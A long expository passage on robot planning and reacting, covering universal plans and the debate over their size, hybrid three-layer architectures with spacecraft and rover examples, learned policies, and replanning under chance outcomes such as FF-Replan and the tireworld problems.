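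Suppose the goal is to have block A on block B. Schoppers's planner works backwards from the goal, much as STRIPS does. The arm must lower A onto B, which requires B to have nothing on it, the hand to be holding A, and the hand to be above B. Each requirement becomes a goal with its own action and requirements. STRIPS stops when it reaches facts that hold at the start, but Schoppers's planner has no start state, so it continues until it has an action for every way in which a requirement could be false.

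The simplified version below merges the arm's movements into picking up and putting down. The robot takes the action in the first row that fits the situation, then looks again.

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| A is on B | Do nothing |
| Another block is on B, and the hand is holding something | Put the held block on the table |
| Another block is on B, and the hand is empty | Pick up the top block of the pile on B |
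| The hand is holding A | Put A on B |
| The hand is holding some other block | Put it on the table |
| Something is on A | Pick up the top block of the pile on A |
| None of the above | Pick up A |

If block C starts on top of A, the robot picks up C, puts it on the table and picks up A. If the baby then drops C onto B, the second row fits, so the robot puts A down, moves C to the table and picks A up again. PLANEX would have had to call STRIPS at this point, because every step of its single plan relied on B staying clear.

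The robot pursues a goal only when it is false, and the planner uses this to end branches of the tree of requirements that might otherwise go on forever. For example, putting a block down requires the hand to be holding one. The robot does this only when its hand is not empty, so the requirement must already hold and the planner can end the branch there.

Building a tower of three blocks, A on B on C, raises the Sussman anomaly again. The patent describes how the planner works out the order of the moves before it is given a starting arrangement, including taking C off A first if necessary. Schoppers wrote in the patent that his 1989 thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, was incomplete and partly incorrect because its method could not always order three or more goals. He also conceded that a complete tree might take up too much memory, in which case the robot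 could regenerate parts of it as needed.

### Counting the policies

A 1989 debate in *AI Magazine* was mainly about memory. Matthew Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that a universal plan would in general be far too big to store, even if working it out took no effort.

Suppose a robot has n sensors that each report yes or no, and it must choose between two actions. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of readings, and a policy assigns one of the two actions to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) policies. Two sensors give 4 combinations and 16 policies. Twenty sensors give 1,048,576 combinations and 2^1,048,576 policies.

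Specifying one of these policies takes about 2ⁿ bits for n sensors, or roughly a million bits for twenty. A clever notation can shorten some descriptions but not most of them. There are fewer than 2^(2ⁿ − 10) strings of bits shorter than 2ⁿ − 10, so any notation can shorten the description by more than ten bits for fewer than one policy in a thousand. A policy for twenty sensors fits in 128 kilobytes, but one for forty would need about 137 gigabytes and one for a hundred would need more than 10³⁰ bits.

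Ginsberg himself counted circuits. A circuit of g logic gates has at most 16 types to choose from for each gate. Each gate has two inputs, and each input comes from one of the g gates or n sensors, as does each of the a outputs that trigger actions. That allows at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits, and there must be enough of them to cover all the policies. With twenty sensors and one output, this works out at about 31,000 gates for a typical policy, and each extra sensor nearly doubles the number.

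The count assumes that every combination of readings can occur, that the current readings are enough to determine the right action, and that the policy could be any function. It therefore describes the average function, and its relevance depends on whether the policies robots need resemble the average.

Ginsberg thought that small differences between situations often call for different responses. If a baby keeps moving your first block while you fetch the second, you might carry both at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. Your choice might even depend on whether the baby is yours, since you can discipline your own more effectively. In chess, moving one piece by a square can change the best move completely. A player planning to trap the opponent's queen can leave the other replies for later, but a universal plan must already include a response to each one.

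Ginsberg saw that his argument could also count against planners, since a computer running a planner is a collection of gates. He replied that people do solve problems by "figuring out what to do", so a machine might too, if the world behaves predictably. But a predictable world might also allow short policies, and his critics focused on this point.

### Variables and memory

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied in the same issue that storing responses uses more space to save time, and that the extra space was worth it. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, challenged the count by denying that sensors are independent. With ten blocks, for instance, there are 90 questions of the form "is this block on that one?", which would allow about 10²⁷ combinations if the answers were independent. Only about 59 million arrangements are physically possible,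 because a block cannot be in two places or sit above itself.

Dependent sensors alone do not keep universal plans small. The number of arrangements of N blocks still grows roughly as N^N, and Schoppers estimated that an average plan would grow almost as fast as the number of situations it covers. Actual universal plans for blocks grew only as N³, so doubling the number of blocks made them about eight times larger. He attributed the difference to variables. In the table above, "the top block of the pile on B" refers to whichever block is there, much like Pengi's the-bee-I-am-attacking. The seven rows never mention C, and they work for any number of blocks.

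Chapman also rejected the premise that a policy could be any function. He pointed out that the same counting argument would prove vision impossible, since the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, and he wrote that finding and exploiting it was most of the work of building a system like Pengi.

Chapman also denied that an agent's action must depend only on its current readings. Pengi's markers carry information from one moment to the next, so it can respond differently to the same readings. He cited a proof by John Tsotsos that vision with no stored state, and no limits on what images can occur, would need exponentially large circuits. With a small amount of state, the circuit grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

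### Copying a stack with 152 gates

Ginsberg's example of a task unsuited to universal plans was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". A universal plan would have to cover more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements of the blocks. Nilsson had solved the task, but with special sensors that detected how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg found it "hardly surprising" that this approach worked.

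Chapman answered with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day that copies whatever stack is furthest to the right. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which allow about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. A circuit of 152 gates determines its actions. A simulated visual system supplies five markers and can move a marker onto another marker, a set distance, to the next object in some direction, or to a block with a given letter. For each marker, the circuit receives only whether the marker is on a block, the table or empty space, which letter is there, and whether it coincides with another marker.

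Suppose that the stack to copy has an E at the bottom. Blockhead copies that block as follows:

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves it down until it hits the table, and moves it back up by one block. It then jumps the marker to the right until there is nothing further. The marker is now on the E at the bottom of the stack to copy.
2. It looks for a block labelled E to use and puts a second marker on it.
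3. It places a third marker on the same block and moves it up until it reaches empty space, then down by one. This marker is now at the top of the pile.
4. If the second and third markers are in different places, something is on top of the wanted block. Blockhead moves the top block to the table, where a fourth marker always stays, and repeats step 3.
5. When the two markers coincide, the wanted block is clear. Blockhead puts it at the position of a fifth marker, which starts on the table and afterwards stays on top of the copy.
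6. It moves the first marker up by one block. If that is empty space, the copy is finished. Otherwise it goes back to step 2 with the new letter.

The circuit never represents the whole arrangement of blocks. When it digs out a block, it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way. The first and fifth markers record progress on the task, which is the internal state that Ginsberg's definition left out.

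The 152 gates do not include the computation needed for vision. As in Sonja, the visual system read the positions and letters of the blocks straight from the program's data. The circuit can find an E among 45 blocks with one command because the visual system does the searching. Ginsberg could have objected to this as he did to Nilsson's sensors. Chapman's defence was that his visual operations were general ones, and that psychological evidence suggested people have them too. The exception was reading letters, but he said colours could be used instead.

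Blockhead is good evidence against the claim that a problem with many arrangements needs a large policy. It is weak evidence about harder tasks, because any pile can go on the table and no choice needs foresight. Chapman called both the program and the problem trivial. He also rejected the hybrid systems that other researchers were proposing for tasks that do need plans.

The two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Ginsberg had explicitly allowed that an agent might prepare for all reasonably likely contingencies, and he thought approximate policies like Pengi were suitable for video games. In a short rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished policies meant to cover every situation from stored results of earlier planning that cover only some, and he thought his critics would accept the distinction.

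### Small, fast and complete

Neither side had proved much about the policies that planning problems need. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström looked for a policy that is small, fast and complete, meaning that its size and running time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and that it reaches the goal from every state where this is possible.

Any two of completeness, small size and speed are easy to get. A table organised as a decision tree covers every situation and is quick to search, but its size may be exponential. A short program can cover every situation by planning from scratch at every step and returning only the first action, but it may be very slow.

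That short program must always find a shortest plan, or it can loop forever without reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is to switch on a lamp, and there is also an irrelevant fan. If the fan is on, the planner returns "fan off, lamp on", and if the fan is off, it returns "fan on, lamp on". Both plans work, but a robot that replans after every step will keep switching the fan on and off and never reach the lamp.

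Jonsson and Bäckström proved that no policy can be small, fast and complete for all planning problems, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. They encoded logical puzzles as planning problems. Each puzzle is a set of clauses, and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. An action either permanently sets a variable to true or false, or ticks off a clause that those settings satisfy. The starting state determines which clauses still need ticking, so a complete policy for a single goal must solve every puzzle with a given number of variables. If that policy were small and fast, it would yield small, fast circuits for an NP-complete problem, which would make the conjecture false.

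This is much better evidence for Ginsberg's position than his own counting argument, because it concerns actual planning problems rather than arbitrary functions. It applies to any way of compressing the policy, including Schoppers's variables, but it does not rule out compact policies for particular kinds of task. Jonsson and Bäckström note that if an algorithm can find shortest plans for some class of problems in polynomial time, that class has a small, fast and complete policy.

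They also report results by Bart Selman, who proved in 1994, under a similar assumption, that for some blocks goals no small, fast policy can always take the fewest moves. Blockhead and the table above avoid this limit because they can move more blocks than necessary. Selman also briefly studied policies with internal state, and Jonsson and Bäckström call the results "not encouraging". Memory helped Chapman with stacking blocks, but it does not seem to solve the problem in general.

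### Responses that a network has learned

A neural network that maps the current state and a goal to an action is also a precomputed policy. Training does the job of Schoppers's planner, and the network's size is fixed before it is used on a new problem. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) asked which problems such a network can solve regardless of how many objects they contain. They studied networks that operate on objects and their relations, such as graph networks and transformers.

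They analysed the network's breadth, which is the number of objects it can relate to each other at once, and its depth, which is its number of layers. They worked out how much of each a problem needs by reasoning backwards from the goal. To uncover a block, for example, the robot must first remove whatever is on it, which may mean removing something on top of that. At each stage it has to preserve at most one condition that it has already achieved, so the breadth needed stays constant. The depth needed grows with the height of the pile.

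Planning problems fall into three kinds, according to the size of network they need. For Gripper, a standard test problem about moving objects with a gripper, a network of constant breadth and depth is enough. Blocks problems and deliveries between cities need constant breadth but more depth as the problems get larger. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a cramped warehouse, the breadth needed also has no fixed limit, so no network of fixed size is likely to solve it in general. Mao and colleagues expect the same wherever space or carrying capacity is scarce.

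They tested the predictions by training networks on problems with ten or fewer objects and then giving them larger ones.

| Task | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose three parts that fit together | 1 | 20% solved | 2% | 0% |
| Choose three parts that fit together | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Find a route between cities | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Find a route between cities | 3, 7 and 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
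| Uncover a block | 3 | 2.9 moves | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Uncover a block | 4, 6 and 8 | 2.5 moves | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The three-layer network for routes was perfect at the size it was trained on and failed on most larger maps. Both networks for blocks always succeeded, because putting random blocks on the table works eventually, but with fifty blocks the shallow one used more than four times as many moves as the deeper one. The better network for each task had more layers for larger problems, so it did more computation after the problem arrived. In this sense, both fit Ginsberg's advice that an agent should look, think and only then leap.

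The strongest recent policies do some of their computation as explicit search. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned network with a short search before each decision. The search simulates actions from the current state and keeps only states in which some fact becomes true for the first time. The network scores all these states together, and the agent moves to the best one, which may be several actions away. With this method, delivering n packages on a grid takes 2n decisions, however large the grid is.

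For very large problems, they made the search coarser. If truck 3 reaches city 7, the search records only that truck 3 is in some city and that some truck is in city 7, so the number of facts to track grows in proportion to the number of objects. With this change, their policies outperformed LAMA, the 2011 planner described earlier, on the learning problems from the 2023 planning competition, which include one with 488 blocks. The lookahead also helps with problems that ordinary graph networks cannot represent well, because it works out some of the relationships that the network would otherwise have to recognise.

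The coarser search can miss solutions that the full version would find. *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (2025) describes a broader version of this trade-off. General policies often come with a guarantee only if the domain meets certain assumptions, whereas a planner that uses learning only to guide its search can still find a solution whenever one exists, as long as the number of states is finite.

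These results show that learned policies can handle problems much larger than any they were trained on, but not that they can handle a new kind of problem, since each policy was trained and tested in a single domain with the same actions. A policy that chooses each action from the current state could well handle Schoppers's baby, because a flattened tower is another arrangement of blocks. But it could not lock the bathroom door unless someone had included that among its actions.

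## How do hybrid systems divide the work between planning and reacting?

By 1989 several researchers had proposed coupling a classical planner to a reactive system. In his reply to Ginsberg, Chapman wrote that this seemed to combine "the worst features of both approaches". He thought planning took so much computation, and reactive systems looked ahead so little, that the two were useless even together, at least as people then understood them.

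Some tasks need both planning and reacting. *Planning in an Open World* (Marks, Hammond and Converse, 1989) describes TRUCKER, a program that runs a simulated parcel service in Chicago. Customers phone in orders all day, so a complete plan made in the morning is soon out of date. Finding the quickest round for even one truck is also a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. But a dispatcher who sent out new instructions after every call would deliver very few parcels. Marks and colleagues therefore had the program plan the routes and left the street-by-street driving to the trucks. They thought the right mix of planning and reacting depended on the task.

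### Firby's packages

Most work on hybrids went into a middle layer between the planner and the motors. *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) proposed the reactive action package, or RAP. Each package has one goal, a test for whether the goal has been reached, and several methods for reaching it. Each method has a context, which specifies when to use it, and a list of steps, which may themselves be packages.

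The interpreter, the program that runs the packages, keeps a queue of tasks and works roughly like this:

1. It takes a package from the queue and runs its success test. If the test passes, the task is finished.
2. Otherwise, it picks a method whose context fits what the robot currently knows.
3. It carries out the method's steps, expanding any that are packages in the same way.
4. It runs the success test again. If the test fails, it goes back to step 2.

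Suppose a robot has to deliver a cup from the kitchen to an office. The packages below are invented, but the two grips and their sensors come from Firby's *Interfacing the RAP System to Real-Time Control* (1993).

| Package | Success test | Context | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the cup | Cup is on the office desk | Robot is holding the cup | Go to the office; put the cup on the desk |
| | | Robot's hand is empty | Go to the kitchen; pick up the cup; go to the office; put the cup on the desk |
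| Pick up the cup | Cup is in the hand | Cup stands clear of other things | Wrap the hand round the cup; wait for the palm sensors |
| | | Something is next to the cup | Pinch the rim; wait for the fingertip sensors |

The robot's hand is empty, so it goes to the kitchen. Nothing is next to the cup, so the robot tries to wrap its hand around it. It misses and knocks the cup against the kettle. The palm sensors detect nothing, the attempt times out, and the success test fails. The kettle is now next to the cup, so the interpreter picks the other method. The fingertip sensors detect the rim, the test passes, and the robot sets off for the office.

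The planner, if there is one, has no part in this recovery and only needs to treat "pick up the cup" as a step that usually works. PLANEX, Shakey's executive, had only one way to push a box, whereas a package has alternatives if someone has written them.

The packages handle another failure less well. If the cup slips out of the hand in the corridor and nothing is monitoring the grip, the robot goes on to the office. There the delivery test fails and, because the hand is empty, the interpreter sends the robot back to the kitchen, past the cup on the corridor floor. A designer could add a grip monitor to the trip, but Firby acknowledged that "truly unexpected events" would always go unnoticed unless they directly affected the tasks under way. He thought that fixing this would take a separate system for working out what was happening in the world.

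### Failures that the robot can detect

A package needs reliable information about whether its actions succeeded or failed. In Firby's original design, the lowest-level actions finished and reported a result. Real robot control, however, consists of processes that run side by side, such as tracking a colour while avoiding obstacles, and no single process can detect whether the robot has picked up a cup. Firby's 1993 proposal has the packages switch groups of these processes on and off, and he called designing such groups "a black art". Each group must signal when it has succeeded or is stuck, and after a success it must hold things steady until the next group takes over.

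Gat (1992) explains in *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* that a navigation routine that almost always notices its failures is much easier to write than one that never fails, and that a robot that notices a failure can try something else.

How much retrying helps depends on how reliably the robot detects failure. Suppose a grip works 70% of the time and each attempt is independent. If the robot detects every failure, three attempts all fail only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, and more attempts can bring this as close to zero as needed. If it misses one failure in ten, 3% of attempts fail without its knowing, and it stops trying after each of those. Even with unlimited attempts, it then ends up without the cup 0.03 / (0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 4% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a grip that failed once because the cup was wet will probably fail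 again, which is a reason to have several methods as well as several attempts.

### The wrench and the warning light

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built a different middle layer, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), at SRI, where Shakey had been built. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987), they describe how PRS keeps a database of beliefs about the world, a set of goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of the procedures it has started, which they treat as the robot's intentions.

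Each procedure has a condition that specifies when it is useful. Its body lists subgoals instead of basic movements, so PRS chooses how to achieve each subgoal only on reaching it. Georgeff and Lansky compare this to driving to the airport, where the driver finds out on the way which lane to get into and when to slow down. They accept that some decisions must be made in advance, for instance when people have to coordinate.

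In their main scenario, a robot on a space station has to fetch a wrench for an astronaut. It uses a procedure for planning a route and then following it. The route is as sketchy as the directions Agre and Chapman gave their walkers: go to the end of the corridor, turn right, then find the third room on the left. On the way, the robot detects a warning light for one of the station's jets. This belief satisfies the condition of a procedure for jet faults. Because the fault matters more than the wrench, PRS puts that procedure on the stack, and the robot deals with the jet before resuming the errand.

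A package queue would miss the light unless a current task was checking for it. In PRS, any new belief can start a procedure, even one unrelated to what the robot is doing. A condition can also combine a belief with a goal, such as "you want a pen and there is one nearby". This handles Agre and Chapman's example of the pen on the desk outside the kitchen, but it works only for opportunities that someone thought to write a procedure for.

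Georgeff and Lansky ran much of this behaviour on a robot called Flakey. They assumed a benign environment and complete, accurate maps, so the runs tested task switching more than the robot's ability to cope with a messy building.

### Three layers and what each one remembers

Around 1990, at least three groups independently designed robots with three layers of control software, including one led by Erann Gat at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), he explains that the designs were alike because different kinds of program have to store different things.

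A plan contains predictions, which can be wrong. Gat describes "running researcher syndrome", in which a robot takes a wrong turn, carries on with its plan, and a researcher has to chase it to press the emergency stop. A robot that remembers nothing avoids this but depends entirely on its sensors. Sonar sometimes gets no echo from a smooth wall because the sound bounces off at an angle, so a robot without memory may drive into a wall it detected a second earlier. Gat therefore keeps predictions in the top layer, memories in the middle layer, and almost no stored information in the bottom one.

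*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes the best-known version, 3T, which uses Firby's packages as its middle layer.

| Layer | Typical work | What it remembers | Time per cycle in 3T | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Ordering jobs, sharing out resources, meeting deadlines | Predictions about the future | Seconds to tens of seconds | A partly ordered list of tasks |
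| Sequencer | Choosing methods, retrying | What has happened so far | Tenths of a second | Commands that switch skills on and off; news of finished tasks |
| Skills | Avoiding obstacles, tracking, gripping | Almost nothing, and only briefly | Milliseconds | Signals such as "hall blocked" |

Little information passes between the layers. The skills exchange images and sonar readings among themselves but send the sequencer only short signals. The planner deals with tasks and does not model individual movements. Bonasso and colleagues argue that this makes planning easier, because one step in the plan can stand for a large family of movements.

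They tested 3T on a simulated repair robot for a space station, and users could break parts of it during a run. In one case, the robot tries to attach itself at the point with the best access to a broken item and finds that the point has failed. The sequencer then moves the robot to another point from a list of alternatives. If the planner detects that the new point also gives good access to the next item, it drops the next move from the plan. If an arm fails, the sequencer uses the other arm and the planner reassigns later jobs. After more serious faults the planner abandons the site, and after enough of them it sends the robot back to its dock.

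Shakey's executive could not take opportunities like dropping the unnecessary move. To do that, a system needs a planner that can look ahead to the next job and a sequencer that reports where the robot actually ended up.

Many 3T robots had no planner. Chip, a robot at the University of Chicago, ran for hours and picked up hundreds of pieces of trash using only skills and packages. A robot at NASA's Johnson Space Center also used only skills and packages to look for people in coloured shirts for thirty or forty minutes. Bonasso and colleagues thought planners should not handle anything that a routine sequence could. This evidence suggests that the middle layer handled most jobs and that the planner was useful only when jobs competed for time or equipment.

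### A planner that only gives advice

In 3T, the planner issues tasks and the sequencer carries them out. In Gat's system, ATLANTIS, the sequencer instead starts and stops the planner as needed and uses the result as advice. Gat presented ATLANTIS as an implementation of Agre and Chapman's view that a plan is something an agent consults, and his results as experimental support for that view.

In one outdoor test, a large rover called Robbie had three places to visit and no map. It covered about forty metres at two metres a minute. Its planner first chose the order B, A, C and kept running as Robbie moved. On the way to A, the cameras detected obstacles that made C easier to reach, and the planner's advice changed to visiting C first. A separate routine steered around the obstacles, recalculating the direction about three times a minute.

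Gat then gave a simulated Robbie the harder job of collecting rocks, photographing wandering Martians and refuelling in time. In one run the planner calculated that the robot did not have enough fuel to collect the red rocks and get home, so the robot went to refuel first. On the way it took a detour around an obstacle without needing to inform the planner. The system ran for more than twenty hours and covered over thirty kilometres. The planner was an ordinary one that searched through predicted states, and Gat could replace it without changing the rest of the code.

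The same approach did well in a contest at the 1993 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. A small robot called Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map but did not know where on the map it was, so it followed the walls and recorded its turns until the sequence matched only one place. Alfred was the only robot to finish, though someone had to tell it when it was near the coffeepot because it had no sensor to detect one. One person wrote all the contest code in three days. Gat called the planning part "trivial and uninteresting" and considered this a strength of the design.

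These demonstrations show that the combination works but not how much the planner adds, because Gat did not run the rock-collecting task with the planner switched off. He attributed the three layers to the speed of current programs, and wrote that a planner could sit in the bottom layer if it could keep up with changes in the world.

### Planners in space

Hybrid systems suit spacecraft. Radio signals can take many minutes to arrive, so people on Earth cannot respond to a fault straight away. There is also nobody nearby to disrupt a plan by shutting a door.

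In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe that was testing new technology on its way to an asteroid. Remote Agent had a planner, an executive written in a language that Gat had developed, and a program that diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. When controllers simulated several faults, Remote Agent reactivated a failed electronics unit, ignored false readings from a sensor, and switched steering methods to work around a thruster that was stuck shut.

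The real fault came on the second day, when Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine and controllers stopped the experiment. A missing lock in the executive had allowed two of its processes to run in an order that left each waiting for the other. That order had never come up in ground testing. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had found a very similar error in another part of the executive with a program that checks every possible order of events. The team judged that the experiment had already met 70% of its objectives, and a six-hour run on 21 May achieved the rest.

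The error was in the software that lets a planner and a controller run at the same time, not in the planner. A pure planner or a pure reactive system wouldn't need that software, so a hybrid can fail in ways they can't.

CASPER, a planner from JPL, ran on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, whose onboard software looked for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods in new images. When the software found one, CASPER revised the schedule to make room for another look. This took minutes, while a separate executive responded within seconds. The system flew from 2003 until the satellite was retired in 2017. JPL estimated that it saved over $1 million a year in operating costs.

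The Perseverance rover on Mars has used an onboard planner since 2023. Its operators used to allow extra time for each activity in case it ran over, so the rover sat idle whenever an activity finished early. The planner can fill the gap by starting later activities sooner. People on Earth still choose the activities.

People on Earth usually choose the Perseverance rover's driving route as a series of waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. In December 2025, Claude, a generative model made by Anthropic, chose the waypoints from the same orbital images and terrain data that human planners use. JPL engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, covering more than 500,000 variables, and made minor changes before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The rover's own navigation software can steer round rocks between waypoints,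 so a slow planner on Earth needs to get only the outline of the route right. Two drives on ground that people had also checked are weak evidence of how often the model would make a serious mistake.

### Slow models above fast ones

Several recent robots also combine a slow part with a fast one, but both parts are neural networks. In Helix, which the robot company Figure introduced in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the spoken instruction seven to nine times a second. A network with 80 million parameters uses the result to control the robot's upper body 200 times a second. A later version, Helix 02, added a third network for balance and whole-body movement that runs 1,000 times a second.

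Other systems run at similar speeds. In Nvidia's GR00T N1, the slow model runs at 10 cycles a second and the fast one at 120. Google's Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, runs its large model in a data centre and a small one on the robot. The system takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a change, but it sends the motors 50 commands a second because it outputs a short run of actions each time.

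Helix's layers look like 3T's, but they divide the work differently. Its slow model passes the fast one a list of numbers that no person can read, and replaces the list several times a second. The list is not a plan, if a plan is a course of action worked out beforehand. The split exists mainly because a large model is too slow to control a hand and a small one lacks the general knowledge needed to follow an unfamiliar request.

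Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, is closer to the older hybrids. One model breaks a long task into steps, looks up information if necessary, and gives each step in ordinary language to a second model that moves the robot. This resembles Chapman's Sonja, except that Sonja took advice from a human.

Figure's demonstrations do not isolate the effect of the split. The company Physical Intelligence came closer with Hi Robot, in which a slow model turns requests and corrections into short commands for a fast controller. In tests on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, Hi Robot followed instructions better than the fast controller alone, and about 40% more accurately than a version that used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as the slow layer. A slow layer therefore helps, but much depends on training it to suit the fast layer's abilities.

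### How Chapman's verdict fared

Chapman was wrong to expect hybrids to be useless. By the mid-1990s, Hexmoor and Kortenkamp reported an emerging consensus that a robot needed both deliberation and reaction. The foreword to a 2017 workshop at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, mentions planners built into Xerox printers and autonomous vehicles, and robots whose planners pass tasks down to a reactive controller.

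His reasons held up better than his conclusion. He had argued that planning took too much computation, and the hybrids reduced that computation by giving the planner much less to do. The people who built hybrids kept a planner because they agreed with him that reactive systems were short-sighted. ATLANTIS and Alfred both followed his principle that a sensible agent needs only a sketchy plan. He expected the new ideas about plans to come from studying how people use them, whereas Gat reached much the same design mostly by finding out which programs worked on robots.

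A more recent criticism is that hybrids still deliberate at too few levels. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso argued in 2014 that researchers had developed many planners but very few actors, meaning systems that decide how to act as well as what to aim for. They considered this a main reason why so few people used automated planning in practice. In their view, an actor should reason at every level, before and during the action, with planning as one of its tools. For example, an actor may need to think about how to use a door's handle as well as how to order a day's errands. In 3T, by contrast, only the top layer looks ahead, and the other layers rely on methods that people wrote in advance.

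Their proposal would have helped with the cup in the corridor. A package that could reason about why the robot's hand was empty might have the robot search the route it had just taken, even if no designer had foreseen the fall. But every level would need a model good enough to reason with, and someone would have to build those models or find a way for the robot to learn them.

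## Is it enough to plan again when something goes wrong?

Shakey's executive and many later systems kept to a plan while its conditions held and made a new one when they failed. Agre and Chapman called this interleaved planning and criticized it. In their view, the plan in such a system describes an ideal future, and the executive tries to force the world to match it. Anything unexpected is then a nuisance, and the planner does no work until something breaks down. They compared this to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction".

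Whether it is enough to plan again after something goes wrong depends on how serious the consequences are. Replanners do well on a surprising number of problems.

### A planner that chooses its luck

The best evidence for replanning comes from FF-Replan, a program for problems in which actions have chance outcomes (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007). The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible results of each action and their probabilities. A planner that uses the full model looks for a policy that does well on average over those results, whereas FF-Replan ignores the probabilities.

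Suppose a robot arm picks up a block successfully three times in four and otherwise drops it on the table. One version of FF-Replan keeps only the likeliest result, so picking up always works. A later version keeps every result but turns each into a separate, certain action, "pick up and hold" and "pick up and drop", and lets the planner use either. Both versions produce a classical planning problem, and FF-Replan then works like this:

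1. It calls FF, the fast classical planner from 2000, to find a plan from the current state.
2. It simulates the plan and stores the action for each state along the way.
3. It takes the stored action for the current state and observes the result.
4. If it has a stored action for the new state, it repeats step 3. If not, it goes back to step 1.

The all-outcomes version of FF-Replan sometimes plans to drop a block. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, but this version can choose the outcome of each action, so it saves one by planning for the arm to drop the block onto the table during the pickup. When the arm picks up the block, it usually holds on to it, and FF-Replan plans again.

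### The competitions of 2004 and 2006

The first international competition for planning when outcomes depend on chance took place in 2004. Most entrants based their planners on Markov decision processes. The organisers' server simulated the world, and each planner had 15 minutes to attempt each problem 30 times. The winner was the version of FF-Replan that assumes each action will have its most likely outcome.

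It did best on 14 problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes, reaching the goal in every attempt on 12 of them. No rival without hand-written advice or learning did this on more than five. The all-outcomes version did not compete, but Yoon and colleagues later ran it on the same problems, and it reached the goal in every attempt on all 14.

They also ran it on the nine domains of the 2006 competition, again unofficially, and compared it with the official winner, a planner called FPG.

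| 2006 domain | What can go wrong | FF-Replan reached the goal | FPG reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | Half the moves end in the wrong place | 93% | 76% |
| Zeno World | An action may need many tries to take effect | 100% | 27% |
| Exploding blocks | A block may destroy whatever it lands on | 52% | 43% |
| Schedule | An overflowing queue may be fatal | 51% | 54% |
| All nine domains | | 77% | 54% |

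The choice of outcomes mattered a great deal. The version that had won in 2004 reached the goal in only about 41% of these runs. It failed on a 2004 travel problem in which each action had a very small chance of taking effect. The most likely result was always that nothing happened, so the simplified problem had no solution.

Yoon and colleagues called FF-Replan a strawman, credited much of its success to FF's speed, and wrote that most of the competition problems did not bring out the difficulties that chance can cause. The server also sent each planner the complete new state after every action, so FF-Replan never had to work out what had gone wrong. Firby's robot, with its cup on the corridor floor, was not given this information.

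Replanning works well on a problem like Elevators because the goal can still be reached after any mistake. As long as that is true and the replanner follows each plan until something unexpected happens, it will eventually succeed, like a robot that keeps retrying its grip.

An agent that plans again only when something goes wrong may take a long time to reach its goal. On the 2006 blocks problems, a planner called FOALP solved every run in an average of 37 actions, while FF-Replan, which works this way, averaged 73 on the runs it completed. *POrTAL* (2025) gives a household example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table. The best route checks the table on the way to the desk. FF-Replan plans as if the cup were certainly in one place, so it will usually go to the desk first and then come back to the table if the cup isn't there.

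### The triangle of roads

Replanning does not help in a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. A robot that drops a block on the table can pick it up again. But a car that gets a flat tire on an empty road and carries no spare is stuck, and feedback reveals the dead end only once the car is in it.

The 2004 competition included a small problem of this kind, in which a car had a 15% chance of a flat on every move. The shortest route to the goal took nine moves. A planner that expects no flats has no reason to pick up spares, so it arrives with probability 0.85⁹, or about 23%. FF-Replan arrived in 7 attempts out of 30, also about 23%. A detour to collect spares would have raised the chance to about 57%.

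In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) replied to FF-Replan with a much harsher version. The roads form a triangle, with the start and the goal at two corners. Only one route, a long one, has a spare tire at every stop. Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025) use the same problem in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, with a 50% chance of a flat on each move.

A simplified version of the triangle has two roads. The short road has k stops, none with a spare, and the long road has a spare at every stop. FF-Replan plans a trip without flats, so it takes the short road. It gets through only if its tires are intact at all k stops. The probability of that is 0.5ᵏ, or 50% for one stop, 12.5% for three, about 3% for five and about 0.1% for ten. On the long road, the driver changes the tire after each flat and always arrives.

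On the short road, everything goes according to plan until the first flat, so FF-Replan has no reason to replan before then. That flat ends the trip. Agre and Chapman's comparison with the car is almost literally true here.

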